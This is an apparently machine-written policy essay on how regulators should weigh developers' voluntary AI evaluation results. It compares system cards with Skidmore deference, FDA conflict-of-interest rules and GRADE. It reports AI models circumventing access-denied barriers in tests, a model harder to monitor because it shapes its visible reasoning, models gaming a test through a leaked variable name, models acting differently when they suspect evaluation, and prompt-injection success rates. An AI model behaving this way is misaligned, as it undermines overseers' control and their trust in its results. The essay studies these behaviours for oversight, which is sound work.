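# How regulators should weigh voluntary AI evaluation results published by developers

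## What developers publish and what regulators must decide

Companies that build large AI models test them before release and publish some of the results. The tests examine whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, whether it misleads its users, and whether its protections hold up under attack. Regulators read the published results when they decide whether to leave a product alone, ask for more information, demand changes or open an investigation. They are free to reject the results, so each time they must decide how much weight to give them.

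The question is awkward because the evidence usually comes from the developer, which the regulator oversees.

### Evaluations and system cards

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards prevent it from doing. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that researchers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Developers then act on the results. If a model proves very capable at hacking, they may make it decline certain tasks for the general public. If it lies or does things it wasn't asked to do, they may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release.

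A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September 2026, is a good example. It opens with seven headline findings, then covers training data, OpenAI's internal use of the model, responses to harmful requests, resistance to attack, health advice, factual errors, alignment (roughly, whether the model keeps to what people intend) and dangerous capabilities. Most of the headline findings are good news for OpenAI, but two are unwelcome. Astra reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in OpenAI's risk policy, the Preparedness Framework. It is also harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it has more control over the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read for signs of misbehaviour.

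A card mixes measurements with judgements, and a regulator has to pull them apart. A typical passage gives a score, then a threshold against which to read the score, then the developer's verdict on what the comparison means. The developer usually supplies all three. The commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of a card that Anthropic published in November 2026, complains that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then decides by feel whether the model has crossed a line. The review asks what higher number would have triggered Anthropic's upper threshold for biological risk, and finds no clear answer. (thezvi agrees with that particular decision, and thinks that most decisions made this way turn out well.)

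A card can also change after publication. OpenAI amended the Astra card on three dates in the month it appeared. On 9 September it added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. On 22 September it replaced Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had run the original tests with a faulty configuration. Any regulator who used the health scores in the first fortnight would therefore have relied on incorrect figures.

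### Tests of capability, behaviour and safeguards

Capability tests measure what a model can do at its best. The Astra card includes TroubleshootingBench, which covers practical laboratory knowledge that is rarely published. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 biological procedures they had used themselves, changing several steps in any that came from a publication. For each procedure, they wrote three questions in which a realistic mistake makes the experiment fail and the model has to say what went wrong. OpenAI gave the 156 questions to 12 independent experts and used the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold. Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% after an adjustment for questions it refused to answer.

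Astra beat most of the experts at diagnosing failed experiments, but that doesn't show how much closer it brings an amateur to a biological weapon. OpenAI acknowledges that its thresholds are rough. For three newer tests, meant to detect the more dangerous Critical level of biological capability, it writes that setting a threshold "is difficult" and that it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus an empirical baseline in one case. In one of these tests, the model predicts how mutations change the function of a human protein, and a perfect score is 1. OpenAI set the threshold at 0.60, and Astra's best result was 0.40. If the experts had favoured 0.40, the same result would have equalled the threshold.

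Behaviour tests measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice. In OpenAI's Respecting Warnings test, the model meets a barrier partway through an office task, such as an access-denied error, and should respect it. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round the barrier in 64% of trials and Astra in 19%. OpenAI wrote the test after it finished training Astra, so Astra cannot have been trained on it. However, the situations are mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the surrounding controls that would plausibly stop many of the attempts in real use.

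Behaviour results are hard to interpret because a model may act differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it is growing. Anthropic's two newest models more often voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and Anthropic concedes that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. OpenAI reported a similar rise for the successor to Astra, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

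Safeguard tests measure whether protections hold when someone attacks them. A common attack on AI agents is prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read while working for someone else. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such attacks, tried 1,810 of them on a version of Astra with its safeguards switched on. The attacks aimed at outcomes such as data theft and unauthorised payments. On this set of attacks, an attacker allowed 15 attempts at each scenario had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but persistent attackers would still sometimes succeed.

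The three types of result do not substitute for one another, and they can support different conclusions about the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, provides an example. The model matched or beat the company's more tightly controlled Claude Mythos 5.1 in every reported test of hacking ability. Anthropic judged the cyber safeguards on Opus 5.5 comparably robust to those on another recent model. Yet when tested as an agent, without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of all the models compared. A regulator worried about misuse would want all of these results, and would want to know which version of the model produced each one. Developers often run capability tests on a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safeguards, because refusals would hide what the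 model can do, but a safeguard test on that version would be meaningless.

Some results are also hard to classify as good or bad. On most behaviour tests, low scores reassure a regulator, but a high capability score is both a selling point and a warning. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Anthropic sells a product that uses this skill to secure customers' code, but an attacker would value it too.

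### Who runs the tests, and what "voluntary" means

Developers carry out first-party evaluations of their own models, while outside bodies carry out third-party evaluations. Most testing is first-party. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, Anthropic states that it ran most evaluations in-house. Outside bodies also test some models. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, tested Astra before release, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was among those that tested the model behind Mythos 5.2. But the distinction is less clear in practice. OpenAI describes the Gray Swan tests as a collaboration, and it summarises SecureBio's findings in its own card, so anyone who reads only the card sees those findings in OpenAI's words. Outside evaluators also complain about short notice and limited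 access.

People call published results "non-binding" in two senses. First, the developer need not publish a given result, and it can choose the test, stop using it or revise the figure. Second, the regulator need not accept a result once it is public. An agency need not believe that Astra circumvents warnings 19% of the time, or agree that 19% is low enough. Strictly speaking, a result is voluntary if the developer chose its content and chose to publish it, and if it binds neither the developer nor the regulator.

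Few evaluation results are now entirely voluntary. In late 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document, unveiled by President Trump, in which they promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. NPR reported that the document was a sign there would be no federal regulation for now, so those promises are voluntary. By contrast, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to disclose how they manage serious risks, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers bring in outside evaluators but does not require it. Anthropic writes in its Fable 5.1 card that it uses a single compliance framework for the Californian law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose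 models.

Even where the law requires disclosure, the developer makes most of the choices that determine what a result looks like. It picks the tests, decides how much effort to spend on them, sets the thresholds, writes the conclusions and decides when to drop a test. In the Astra card, OpenAI retired several tests, some of them because they had become saturated, meaning that recent models score so near the top that the test no longer tells them apart. That is a reasonable ground for dropping a test, but the decision was OpenAI's, and a regulator who had been tracking one of those scores from model to model could no longer do so. Regulators should therefore treat "voluntary" as a matter of degree and ask which parts of each result the developer was free to choose.

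### The information gap

Regulators mostly cannot rerun the tests, which gives them more reason to worry about those choices. One of the more persuasive findings in the Astra card comes from a simulation on more than 54,000 coding tasks drawn from OpenAI's internal work, in which Astra was flagged for higher-severity misbehaviour roughly half as often as its predecessor. Nobody outside OpenAI has those tasks. Several of the biology tests use unpublished laboratory data, so the model cannot have seen the answers in training, but outsiders cannot easily repeat the tests. The public also never gets the helpful-only versions.

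Some flaws are visible only to the developer. In one of the retired biology tests, the model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told that exactly one would. When OpenAI's staff read the transcripts, they found that some interim versions had worked this out from a variable in the test environment whose name included "single_true". Readers could not have learned this from the published score alone. OpenAI's disclosure of the flaw counts in its favour, but a regulator has no independent way of knowing how many such discoveries went unmentioned.

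Regulators are also short of time and staff. Anthropic issued three cards between 1 September and 10 November 2026, the first of them more than 200 pages long. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed the Astra card by less than eleven weeks. An agency that took three months to replicate one set of results would finish after the next model had replaced the one it studied. NPR cites an estimate that only a few dozen organisations in the world do this kind of evaluation, and experienced evaluators often have past or present ties to the companies they assess. Public agencies presumably recruit from the same small pool.

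The developer knows the most about its model and has the most to gain from a favourable interpretation of the evaluation results. Reassuring safety results make a release easier to defend, and impressive capability results help sell the model.

One influential response is called "trust but verify". The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, a 2025 study that the state's governor commissioned, first outlined this approach to regulating advanced models, and it shaped SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning. Policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because acting too early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. California's approach is to make more evidence public. Companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design their own risk practices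 and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies gain powers to check the claims.

This makes sense as a design for a law, but verification is slow and partial, so officials must often act on a claim that nobody has yet checked. The worry is older than the Californian law. *AI System Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, argued that disclosures are valuable mainly to the extent that they contribute to accountability, and that critical evaluation is one essential way to make them do so. Some commenters on NTIA's inquiry were frustrated with decades of self-regulation in technology. Others warned of "audit-washing", the use of weak audits to make a system look safer than it is. NTIA recommended compulsory audits for high-risk systems, where regulators have the authority to require them.

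### Between acceptance and dismissal

Regulators need to weigh published results rather than accept them at face value or ignore them. Accepting them would hand the decision to the developer, which has the largest stake in it and chose the tests and thresholds. Ignoring them because the developer is biased would discard much of the best evidence available, including findings the developer had a strong incentive to withhold, such as Astra's reduced monitorability.

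A regulator looking for something in between has to begin with the law, which determines what kind of weight an official may give to a statement that binds nobody. The best-known model in the United States is the Supreme Court's 1944 decision in Skidmore v. Swift. The regulator then examines the result itself, asking whether it supports the developer's claim, how thoroughly the developer tested, how fully it reported, and whether the result agrees with what the developer has said at other times and to other audiences and with what other people have measured. The regulator considers the developer's self-interest after these questions because it is present in every card, and nobody can tell a careful card from a careless one by suspicion alone. Findings from outside evaluators may then raise or lower the weight. Where gaps remain, statutes such as SB 53 and the EU AI Act give some regulators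 the power to demand more than the developer published. Finally, the regulator grades the result and makes the decision, which may be due before the developer has answered.

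## Legal doctrines that give evidence graded weight

Like regulators weighing voluntary evaluations, US judges have long had to decide how much weight to give a government agency's non-binding interpretation of a statute. Under their main standard, Skidmore weight, the answer depends on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent the interpretation is. This standard is only partly useful to a regulator reading a system card, because it applies to legal opinions from public agencies rather than test scores from developers. Drug regulators and medical researchers have built graded schemes for factual evidence, which cover some of what Skidmore does not.

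### The fire guards at Swift

The standard comes from *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), a Supreme Court case about overtime pay. Seven employees of a meat-packing plant in Fort Worth, Texas, had agreed to spend three and a half to four nights a week in the company's fire hall or within hailing distance of it, in addition to their day jobs. Their only duty was to answer alarms, which were rare. The company provided beds and recreation and paid a small fixed sum per alarm. The men claimed that the nights were working time under the Fair Labor Standards Act and sued for about $77,000 in overtime, damages and legal fees. Two lower courts ruled against them.

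Congress had left it to the courts to decide which cases fell within the Act. It had also created an Administrator, who investigated workplaces and could ask a court to stop violations, but whose opinions bound nobody. The Administrator had published his views on waiting time in Interpretative Bulletin No. 13, which gave examples instead of an all-or-nothing rule. One example was the operator of a small telephone exchange in her own home, who usually gets several hours of unbroken sleep and so is not working all night just because someone might call. In general, he thought, whether waiting time counted as work depended on how free employees were to do as they liked and how long they went without active work. He applied these tests to the fire guards in a brief to the Court, concluding that their sleeping and eating time did not count as work, but that the rest of their time on call did, because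 nothing suggested that they would have chosen to spend it that way.

No statute specified how much weight courts should give the Administrator's opinion. Justice Robert Jackson, writing for the Court, held that it did not bind judges but that they could properly turn to it for guidance. Its weight would depend on the thoroughness of the Administrator's consideration, the validity of his reasoning, his consistency with earlier and later statements, and anything else that gave the opinion "power to persuade, if lacking power to control". The Court did not apply these factors itself. It sent the case back for the lower courts to reconsider the facts, because they had wrongly assumed that waiting could never count as work.

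Jackson's reasons for respecting the Administrator matter as much as the list. The Administrator made his policies "in pursuance of official duty", with more specialised experience and broader investigations and information than a judge was likely to have in one case. His views also determined which employers the government would take to court, and Jackson thought that public enforcement and private lawsuits should follow different standards only for very good reasons. But the Administrator's views could not be conclusive, because he had not reached them by hearing evidence from both parties to a dispute.

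### From Mead to Loper Bright

In 1984 the Supreme Court overshadowed *Skidmore* with a stronger rule, *Chevron* deference. Under it, a court had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if the judge would have read it differently. *United States v. Mead Corp.* (2001) decided how courts should treat agency opinions that did not qualify for *Chevron* deference.

The Customs Service let Mead import day planners duty-free between 1989 and 1993, then reclassified them as bound diaries, which carried a 4% tariff. Its first letter explained little. After Mead protested, Customs wrote a second, carefully reasoned letter, which it never published. The Supreme Court doubted that Congress meant such letters to have the force of law, since 46 customs offices issued 10,000 to 15,000 of them a year. It refused the letter Chevron deference but held that courts could still give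 it respect under Skidmore, in proportion to its power to persuade.

The factors can conflict, as they did in the Mead letter, where Customs had reasoned with care but reversed its own practice. The Court left the lower court to weigh them, but it described a scale from "great respect" to "near indifference". Its example of near indifference was an interpretation that an agency had advanced for the first time in a litigation brief. Similarly, a safety argument that a developer first produces during an investigation deserves less weight than one it published beforehand, because the developer wrote the later argument to defend itself.

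In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled Chevron and held that the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies act and how courts review them, requires judges to decide questions of law for themselves. Agency views can still inform that judgment, and the Court quoted Jackson's sentence with approval. It added that an agency's reading may be especially informative where it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. The Court stressed that judges had traditionally given agency views "respect", which never obliged them to defer.

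### How much difference Skidmore makes

Hickman and Krueger's *In Search of the Modern Skidmore Standard* (2007) examined five years of federal appeals court decisions that applied Skidmore after Mead, to see which of two models the judges followed. Under the independent-judgment model, a court decides for itself what the statute means and gives the agency's argument no more weight than anyone else's. Under the sliding-scale model, the court uses the Skidmore factors to decide how far to defer. The appeals courts overwhelmingly used the sliding scale. Agencies won more than 60% of the cases, a rate that Hickman and Krueger call highly deferential and that contradicts two smaller studies.

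A win rate is a poor measure of weight, though, because an agency with a sound reading of the statute should win whether or not the judge gives it credit for being an agency. Comparing similar cases with and without Skidmore would be more informative, and Goodwin and Holm (2026) come close to doing so in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*. They work with the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favours regulation, and examined 91 lower-court decisions from the 14 months after Loper Bright. In 49 of these, judges had to find the best reading of an ambiguous term without concluding that Congress had left the matter to the agency. Agencies won eight of the 15 cases in which judges used some part of Skidmore (53%) and 19 of the other 34 (56%).

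Fifteen cases are too few to prove that Skidmore has no effect, and the judges chose when to use it. Still, the comparison should caution anyone who wants to copy the standard. Jacobi and Mickel (2025), in *Skidmore in the Post-Loper Bright Era of Environmental Law*, argue that Skidmore now plays a central role in judicial review, but most judges in this sample did not use it, and those who did reached much the same results as those who didn't. A regulator could just as easily praise a system card's thoroughness and then make the decision it would have made anyway. A grade is worth assigning only if officials know in advance what a higher or lower one would change.

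### Deferential and educational Skidmore

Since Loper Bright, lawyers have disagreed about whether Skidmore gives an agency any credit for being an agency. In *Against Deferential Skidmore*, McGinnis and Pillari (2026) separate two meanings of "weight". Evidentiary weight is the credit an argument earns through its reasons and sources, whoever makes it. Institutional weight is the extra credit a court gives an argument because it comes from an agency. Under what they call "educational Skidmore", a judge learns from the agency much as from an expert witness and gives evidentiary weight only. Under "deferential Skidmore", the judge also gives institutional weight, so the agency starts the case with an advantage.

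McGinnis and Pillari argue that deferential Skidmore is unlawful because the Administrative Procedure Act prescribes deference to agencies on facts but not on law, and because the government should not enter a lawsuit with an advantage that its opponent lacks. Their main practical argument is that the agency's experts must already have explained their reasons to the officials who run the agency, so they can explain them to a judge. If they persuade the judge, deference is unnecessary. McGinnis and Pillari also doubt the history. Neither the fire guards nor the government asked the Court for deference in 1944, and in the next few years the Court used the decision almost entirely in disputes over wages. They think the decision protected employers who had relied on official guidance and would otherwise face crippling damages.

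Most scholars and some courts disagree with them. In Lopez v. Garland (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered when a theft counts as a crime of moral turpitude, which can lead to deportation. It held that the view of the Board of Immigration Appeals was entitled to respect because of the Board's thoroughness, consistency and relative expertise. The law firm Benesch describes the ruling as modest, since the judges accepted that they could no longer defer and gave the Board only its "due respect". Michael Kagan, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End*, objects that they adopted the Board's reading without working out the best one for themselves.

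In Mayfield v. Department of Labor, decided the same year, the Fifth Circuit (Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi) treated Skidmore as almost redundant, because a court should adopt the best reading whether or not it is the agency's. *The Skidmore Compromise* (Zaic, 2026) proposes a middle course in which a judge would defer to the agency only to break a tie between two equally good readings.

The Supreme Court has done little to resolve this. *Anticipating a New Modern Skidmore Standard* (Hickman, 2025) notes that Loper Bright contained only a few references to Skidmore and little guidance on how to apply it. According to Gluck's *A year after Loper Bright*, the Court did not use the word "Skidmore" in the following year. In three cases, however, the justices interpreted a statute themselves and then pointed out that the agency had long read it the same way, which Gluck calls "shadow Skidmore".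 Lower courts still rely on the original sentence. National Law Review's *Tax Regulations Go Down* (2026) reports a July 2026 ruling in which the Court of Federal Claims quoted it but struck down the Treasury's regulation.

Two Supreme Court actions in 2026 touch on the subject without settling it. In April the Court agreed to hear Beaird v. United States, according to Bloomberg Government's *Justices to Consider Deference Courts Owe to Sentencing Guidance* (2026). The Federal Public Defender's *Brief for Petitioner* (2026) asks whether a 1993 precedent still states the right rule for deferring to the US Sentencing Commission's commentary on its own guidelines, a separate doctrine that bears on Skidmore only indirectly. In June the Court set aside a ruling that had upheld energy standards for furnaces and water heaters. Gas associations had argued that the lower court had deferred too much,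 but the Court told it to reconsider because the government had changed its position, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Reopens DOE's Rarely Challenged Efficiency Standards*.

### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

Skidmore governs how courts weigh agencies' legal views. None of the three Supreme Court decisions requires regulators to apply it to companies' test results. A regulator can only borrow the reasoning, so it has to check separately whether each of Jackson's grounds for respect applies to those results.

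Specialised experience and wider information carry over to developers, perhaps with more force, because a developer can read transcripts and test versions of its model that officials usually cannot see. Official duty does not carry over, because the Administrator worked for the public and had nothing to gain from the fire guards' wages, while a developer answers to its owners and sells the product it is testing. Jackson's argument about uniform enforcement doesn't apply either, since a developer doesn't decide whom the government pursues. The law gives no special credit to expert companies, even when they know as much as the regulator. Ballotpedia's *Skidmore deference* quotes a critic who points out that courts don't defer to Verizon and AT&T, though both understand telecommunications law very well, and who concludes that Skidmore is a privilege for the government. If so, the privilege comes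 with public office and developers have no claim to it.

Regulators should therefore follow a rule close to educational Skidmore, giving a developer weight for the reasons and evidence it shows and none for its status. Judges may keep disagreeing about whether agencies deserve institutional weight, but even those who favor deference rely on features of agencies that companies lack. If a famous laboratory and an unknown one publish the same test with the same documentation, the results should count equally. A developer's record of safety predictions that held up after release can still count in favor of its next prediction, because that record is evidence others can check.

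Mayfield's dilemma, that a conclusion may add nothing if the decision-maker must find the evidence persuasive anyway, works for statutes because a judge can read the text and reach an answer alone. It does not defeat this rule, because nobody can work out from first principles how often a model circumvents an access-denied error. Someone has to run the test, and the result is new information even to a regulator who does not trust the developer.

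Giving weight to consistency is also easier to justify for facts than for law. The merits of a legal argument do not depend on whether the agency made the same argument last year, so critics can ask why judges should care about consistency. McGinnis and Pillari answer that people had relied on the earlier view. For factual claims, consistency bears directly on accuracy. If a developer reports different numbers for the same test at different times, at least one of them is wrong or measures something else.

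McGinnis and Pillari assume experts can explain themselves fully, but developers sometimes can't do so in public. OpenAI's simulation on 54,000 internal coding tasks may be excellent evidence, but publishing the tasks could expose private work. A regulator that weighs results only by the reasons shown will sometimes undervalue a true one. The developer can reduce this problem by showing the material to the regulator in confidence. If the developer refuses, the result should get less weight, because a developer with poor evidence would have a strong reason to call it secret.

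Hickman and Krueger propose that courts should balance the agency's comparative expertise against the risk that it is acting arbitrarily. For a developer, the equivalent risk is self-interest, and the balance differs between parts of the same card. When a developer reports how many of 1,810 attacks succeeded, it knows much more than the regulator, and the count leaves limited room for judgement, though choosing the attacks leaves plenty. When it concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable, it has no special expertise, because how much risk the public should bear is not a technical question, and its self-interest is strongest. The count can therefore deserve substantial weight, while the conclusion about risk deserves very little.

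### Scalia's objection

In his dissent from the Supreme Court's decision in Mead, Justice Antonin Scalia rejected the sliding scale. He called Skidmore "an empty truism", because judges should obviously consider what well-informed experts think. He predicted that using it as a legal test would bring "uncertainty, unpredictability, and endless litigation", since nobody could tell beforehand how a court would combine the factors. He preferred a yes-or-no test, under which courts should accept a reading if it was reasonable and was the agency's authoritative position.

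The majority replied that Congress gives agencies power in many different ways and cannot have intended only two outcomes, full deference or none, so it chose to "tailor deference to variety". It also doubted that Scalia's test was as clear as it looked, because the thousands of customs letters were all in some sense official and judges would still have to decide which ones were authoritative. It considered Jackson's practical criteria a more reliable guide.

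Scalia was largely right about the confusion. Goodwin and Holm found that some judges treat the factors as an optional aid, others use them only when the subject is technical, and a few seem to think they must consider them in every case. But Chevron, the simpler rule, did not last. The Supreme Court recounted in Loper Bright that by 2024 Chevron had gathered so many preconditions and exceptions that some courts bypassed it. A simple rule tends to gain exceptions when the cases it covers vary this much.

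Regulators would face the same choice. They could accept every card from a developer that has signed certain commitments, or disregard every result that no outsider has confirmed. Either policy would be predictable but often wrong. But unpredictable grading would create a problem for regulators that it doesn't create for judges. Developers decide what to publish before they know how a regulator will treat it, and a company that can't tell whether releasing its transcripts will earn extra weight has less reason to release them. An agency can announce its criteria beforehand, unlike a court, which mostly explains its approach in individual cases.

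### Two schemes built for factual evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs largely on the basis of trials that the manufacturer paid for. Its regulations (21 CFR Part 54) address one source of bias, the financial interests of the clinical investigators who run those trials. The manufacturer must either certify that its investigators have none of the listed interests or disclose the ones they have. The listed interests include pay that depends on the result, a patent on the product, shares worth more than $50,000 in a publicly traded sponsor, and any stake in a private one.

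Disclosure does not disqualify a study. The FDA considers how large the interest is and whether the design of the trial protected the result, for example by hiding from investigators which patients received the drug, by using objective outcomes, or by having someone else measure them. If a serious question about the data remains, the FDA has a range of options:

- audit the data that came from the investigator in question;
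- ask the manufacturer for further analyses, such as what the overall result looks like without that investigator's patients;
- ask for an independent study to confirm the result;
- refuse to use the study as a basis for its decision.

This is a better model than Skidmore for handling self-interest. Self-interest is a reason to examine the design more closely, and the response can match the seriousness of the problem. An AI regulator could similarly ask to see a sample of transcripts or a score recalculated without a suspect group of questions. Developers could adopt some protections in advance by fixing a threshold before they see the score, or by hiding from graders which model produced an answer.

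Part 54 would only partly suit AI evaluation. It mainly concerns outside investigators, and the application only has to identify those who are the manufacturer's employees, presumably because their interest is obvious. Developers' own staff do most AI evaluation, so a regulator would learn little from a similar disclosure rule. The FDA's option of refusing to rely on a trial also depends on its approval system. A drug cannot go on sale until the FDA approves it, so a refusal hurts the manufacturer. AI models usually go on sale without any such approval. If a regulator refuses to rely on a system card, the model stays on the market and the regulator has less information than before, so the refusal achieves little unless the regulator can also demand better evidence.

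Medicine has a more general scheme called GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. An international working group began developing it in 2000, and panels that write treatment guidelines use it to state how certain they are about a treatment's effect. There are four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. The panel then moves the rating down, by one level for a serious problem and two for a very serious one, on any of five grounds:

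| Ground for lowering the rating | What the panel asks |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Did flaws in the way the studies were run distort the result? |
| Inconsistency | Do the studies disagree without a good explanation? |
| Indirectness | Did the studies measure something other than what the panel needs to know? |
| Imprecision | Are the numbers too small to pin down the effect? |
| Publication bias | Are unfavourable studies likely to be missing? |

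A panel can also raise the rating, mostly for observational evidence, if the effect is large, if it grows with the dose, or if known distortions would have hidden the effect rather than created it.

Suppose several small randomised trials find that a drug lowers blood pressure, and a panel wants to know whether it prevents strokes. The evidence starts at high certainty. The panel lowers it one level because blood pressure is only an indirect guide to strokes, and another because the trials were too small to give a precise estimate. It must record both reasons for the final rating of low certainty. A regulator could also mark down the TroubleshootingBench result for GPT-6 Astra for indirectness, since diagnosing failed experiments is quite different from making a weapon.

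Three of the grounds roughly match Jackson's list. Risk of bias is close to thoroughness, inconsistency is close to consistency, and indirectness is one way reasoning can be invalid. Imprecision and publication bias have no counterpart on his list, because a legal opinion has no sample size and no unpublished unsuccessful trials. Test results can have both problems, so a regulator that used only the Skidmore factors would miss them. Sponsors' interests tend to bias published results, but GRADE does not automatically mark evidence down for company funding. The panel has to find the effect of the interest in how the studies were run or in what seems to be missing.

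GRADE also rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. A panel can strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence if patients would otherwise probably die. The same separation would help an AI regulator, who must still decide what to do after giving little weight to a developer's reassuring result. When the possible harm is catastrophic, the regulator may be justified in acting firmly on weak evidence of danger, and may need more than weak evidence of safety before leaving a product alone.

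The method is also limited here because it usually rates a body of studies, whereas a regulator may have one developer's single run of a test that nobody else has tried. In medicine, there is broad agreement that randomised trials should start with the highest rating. AI evaluation has no agreed ranking of test designs, so any grading scale for AI results has to set its own starting point. Two panels can also grade the same evidence differently, but they must write down each step, so a reader can see exactly where they disagreed. This partly answers Scalia, because readers can inspect the judgement even if they can't predict it.

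### The duty to give reasons

A federal agency that relies on company data must also satisfy the Administrative Procedure Act. Courts decide questions of law for themselves, but they review an agency's policy choices more leniently, setting them aside if they are "arbitrary" or "capricious". In Loper Bright, the Supreme Court described this test as whether the agency engaged in reasoned decision-making, citing Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm, a 1983 decision about car safety.

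In that case, the federal highway safety agency had withdrawn a rule that required airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. Manufacturers planned to comply almost entirely with automatic belts that passengers could detach, so the agency no longer expected the rule to save many lives. The Court found the withdrawal arbitrary because the agency had not considered requiring airbags instead and had dismissed the benefits of the belts too quickly. It held that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made.

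A regulator that relied on a system card would therefore have to explain why. It would need to identify the result, say why the test bears on the risk that its statute covers, and address important evidence on the other side. Repeating the developer's verdict would not be enough, because the duty to explain belongs to the agency. The duty also protects developers, since an agency that rejected a careful, well-documented result only because a company had produced it would struggle to defend that in court. Judges don't redo the science, so they give an agency wide freedom to decide how much weight a result deserves, but they are much stricter about whether it explains its decision.

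In Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency should not base a rule on important data that only the agency knows. A regulator that relies on a developer's confidential test material to write a general rule may therefore have to disclose enough of it for others to criticise. This is less of a problem when the regulator uses the material only to decide what to ask next.

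These duties have gaps. They bind federal agencies, while California, New York and Illinois, whose laws require some AI disclosures, have their own rules for reviewing officials' decisions. According to the National Law Review, Loper Bright doesn't bind the states, though state courts may learn from it. Federal courts also generally refuse to review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, under the Supreme Court's ruling in Heckler v. Chaney (1985). That covers what is probably the most common use of a system card, in which an official reads it, finds it reassuring and does nothing. A judge is unlikely to ask for the official's reasons, so an agency that wants them on record has to require its staff to write down which results they relied on.

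## Checking that the result supports the claim

An official who records which results supported a decision should also record the decision, because a result strong enough for one purpose can be far too weak for another.

### What the regulator is deciding

Regulators might use a system card for five kinds of decision, and each requires them to establish something different.

| Decision | What the regulator has to establish | How far one published result goes |
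|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to inspect | This model or company deserves attention before others | Often far enough |
| Judging whether a legal threshold is met | The facts match the wording of the law | Far enough only if the test measures what the law names |
| Clearing or halting a release | The risk is acceptable, or it is not | Rarely far enough |
| Writing a rule | A problem affects many developers and will affect future models | One example among the many a rule needs |
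| Imposing a penalty | A particular developer broke a particular duty | Useful mainly as a record of what the developer knew and told the public |

In OpenAI's Respecting Warnings test, GPT-6 Astra looked for a way round barriers far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. If an agency has enough staff to inspect only one deployment this quarter, the result is a good reason to start with a company that still runs Sol. The agency only needs the order of the two models to be right, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores on a test of this kind also tended to do better in real use. If the order is wrong, the agency loses a few weeks of work.

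The agency cannot use the same result to clear Astra for release, because that decision depends on how often Astra circumvents barriers in real use, how much damage follows and whether other controls stop it. The agency cannot learn these things from a test that used mostly low-stakes tasks and left out those controls. Astra's 19% rate on the test does not justify halting the release either, since the finished product might block most of the attempts.

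Developers set their own thresholds, which are easy to mistake for legal ones. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for a model released in October, assesses the model against "Critical Capability Levels" that Google defined. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, which quotes the report, Google "cannot rule out" that the model without its safeguards is approaching the level at which its biological information could contribute to severe harm. That admission would justify an inspection. But a statute may use other words, such as a material increase in the risk of mass casualties, and the agency has to decide for itself whether the facts fit them.

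In Europe, these decisions carry legal force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's obligations on general-purpose models, including by requesting corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026).

### From score to claim

Suppose a developer claims that its model gives novices no meaningful help with a biological weapon. Nobody can test this directly, because it would mean asking novices to build one. The developer has to reason from something it can measure. Imagine that it uses TroubleshootingBench, the test of failed laboratory procedures in the Astra card, on a model weaker than Astra. The argument then has six links:

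1. **Threat considered:** someone without laboratory training tries to produce and release a dangerous pathogen with the model's advice.
2. **Stand-in task:** the model diagnoses mistakes in laboratory procedures.
3. **Elicitation:** staff try to bring out the model's full ability, using a version without safeguards and a range of prompts and tools.
4. **Score:** the model gets 30% of the questions right.
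5. **Cut-off:** the developer adopts OpenAI's indicative threshold of 36.4%.
6. **Conclusion:** the model is below the threshold, so it gives novices no meaningful help.

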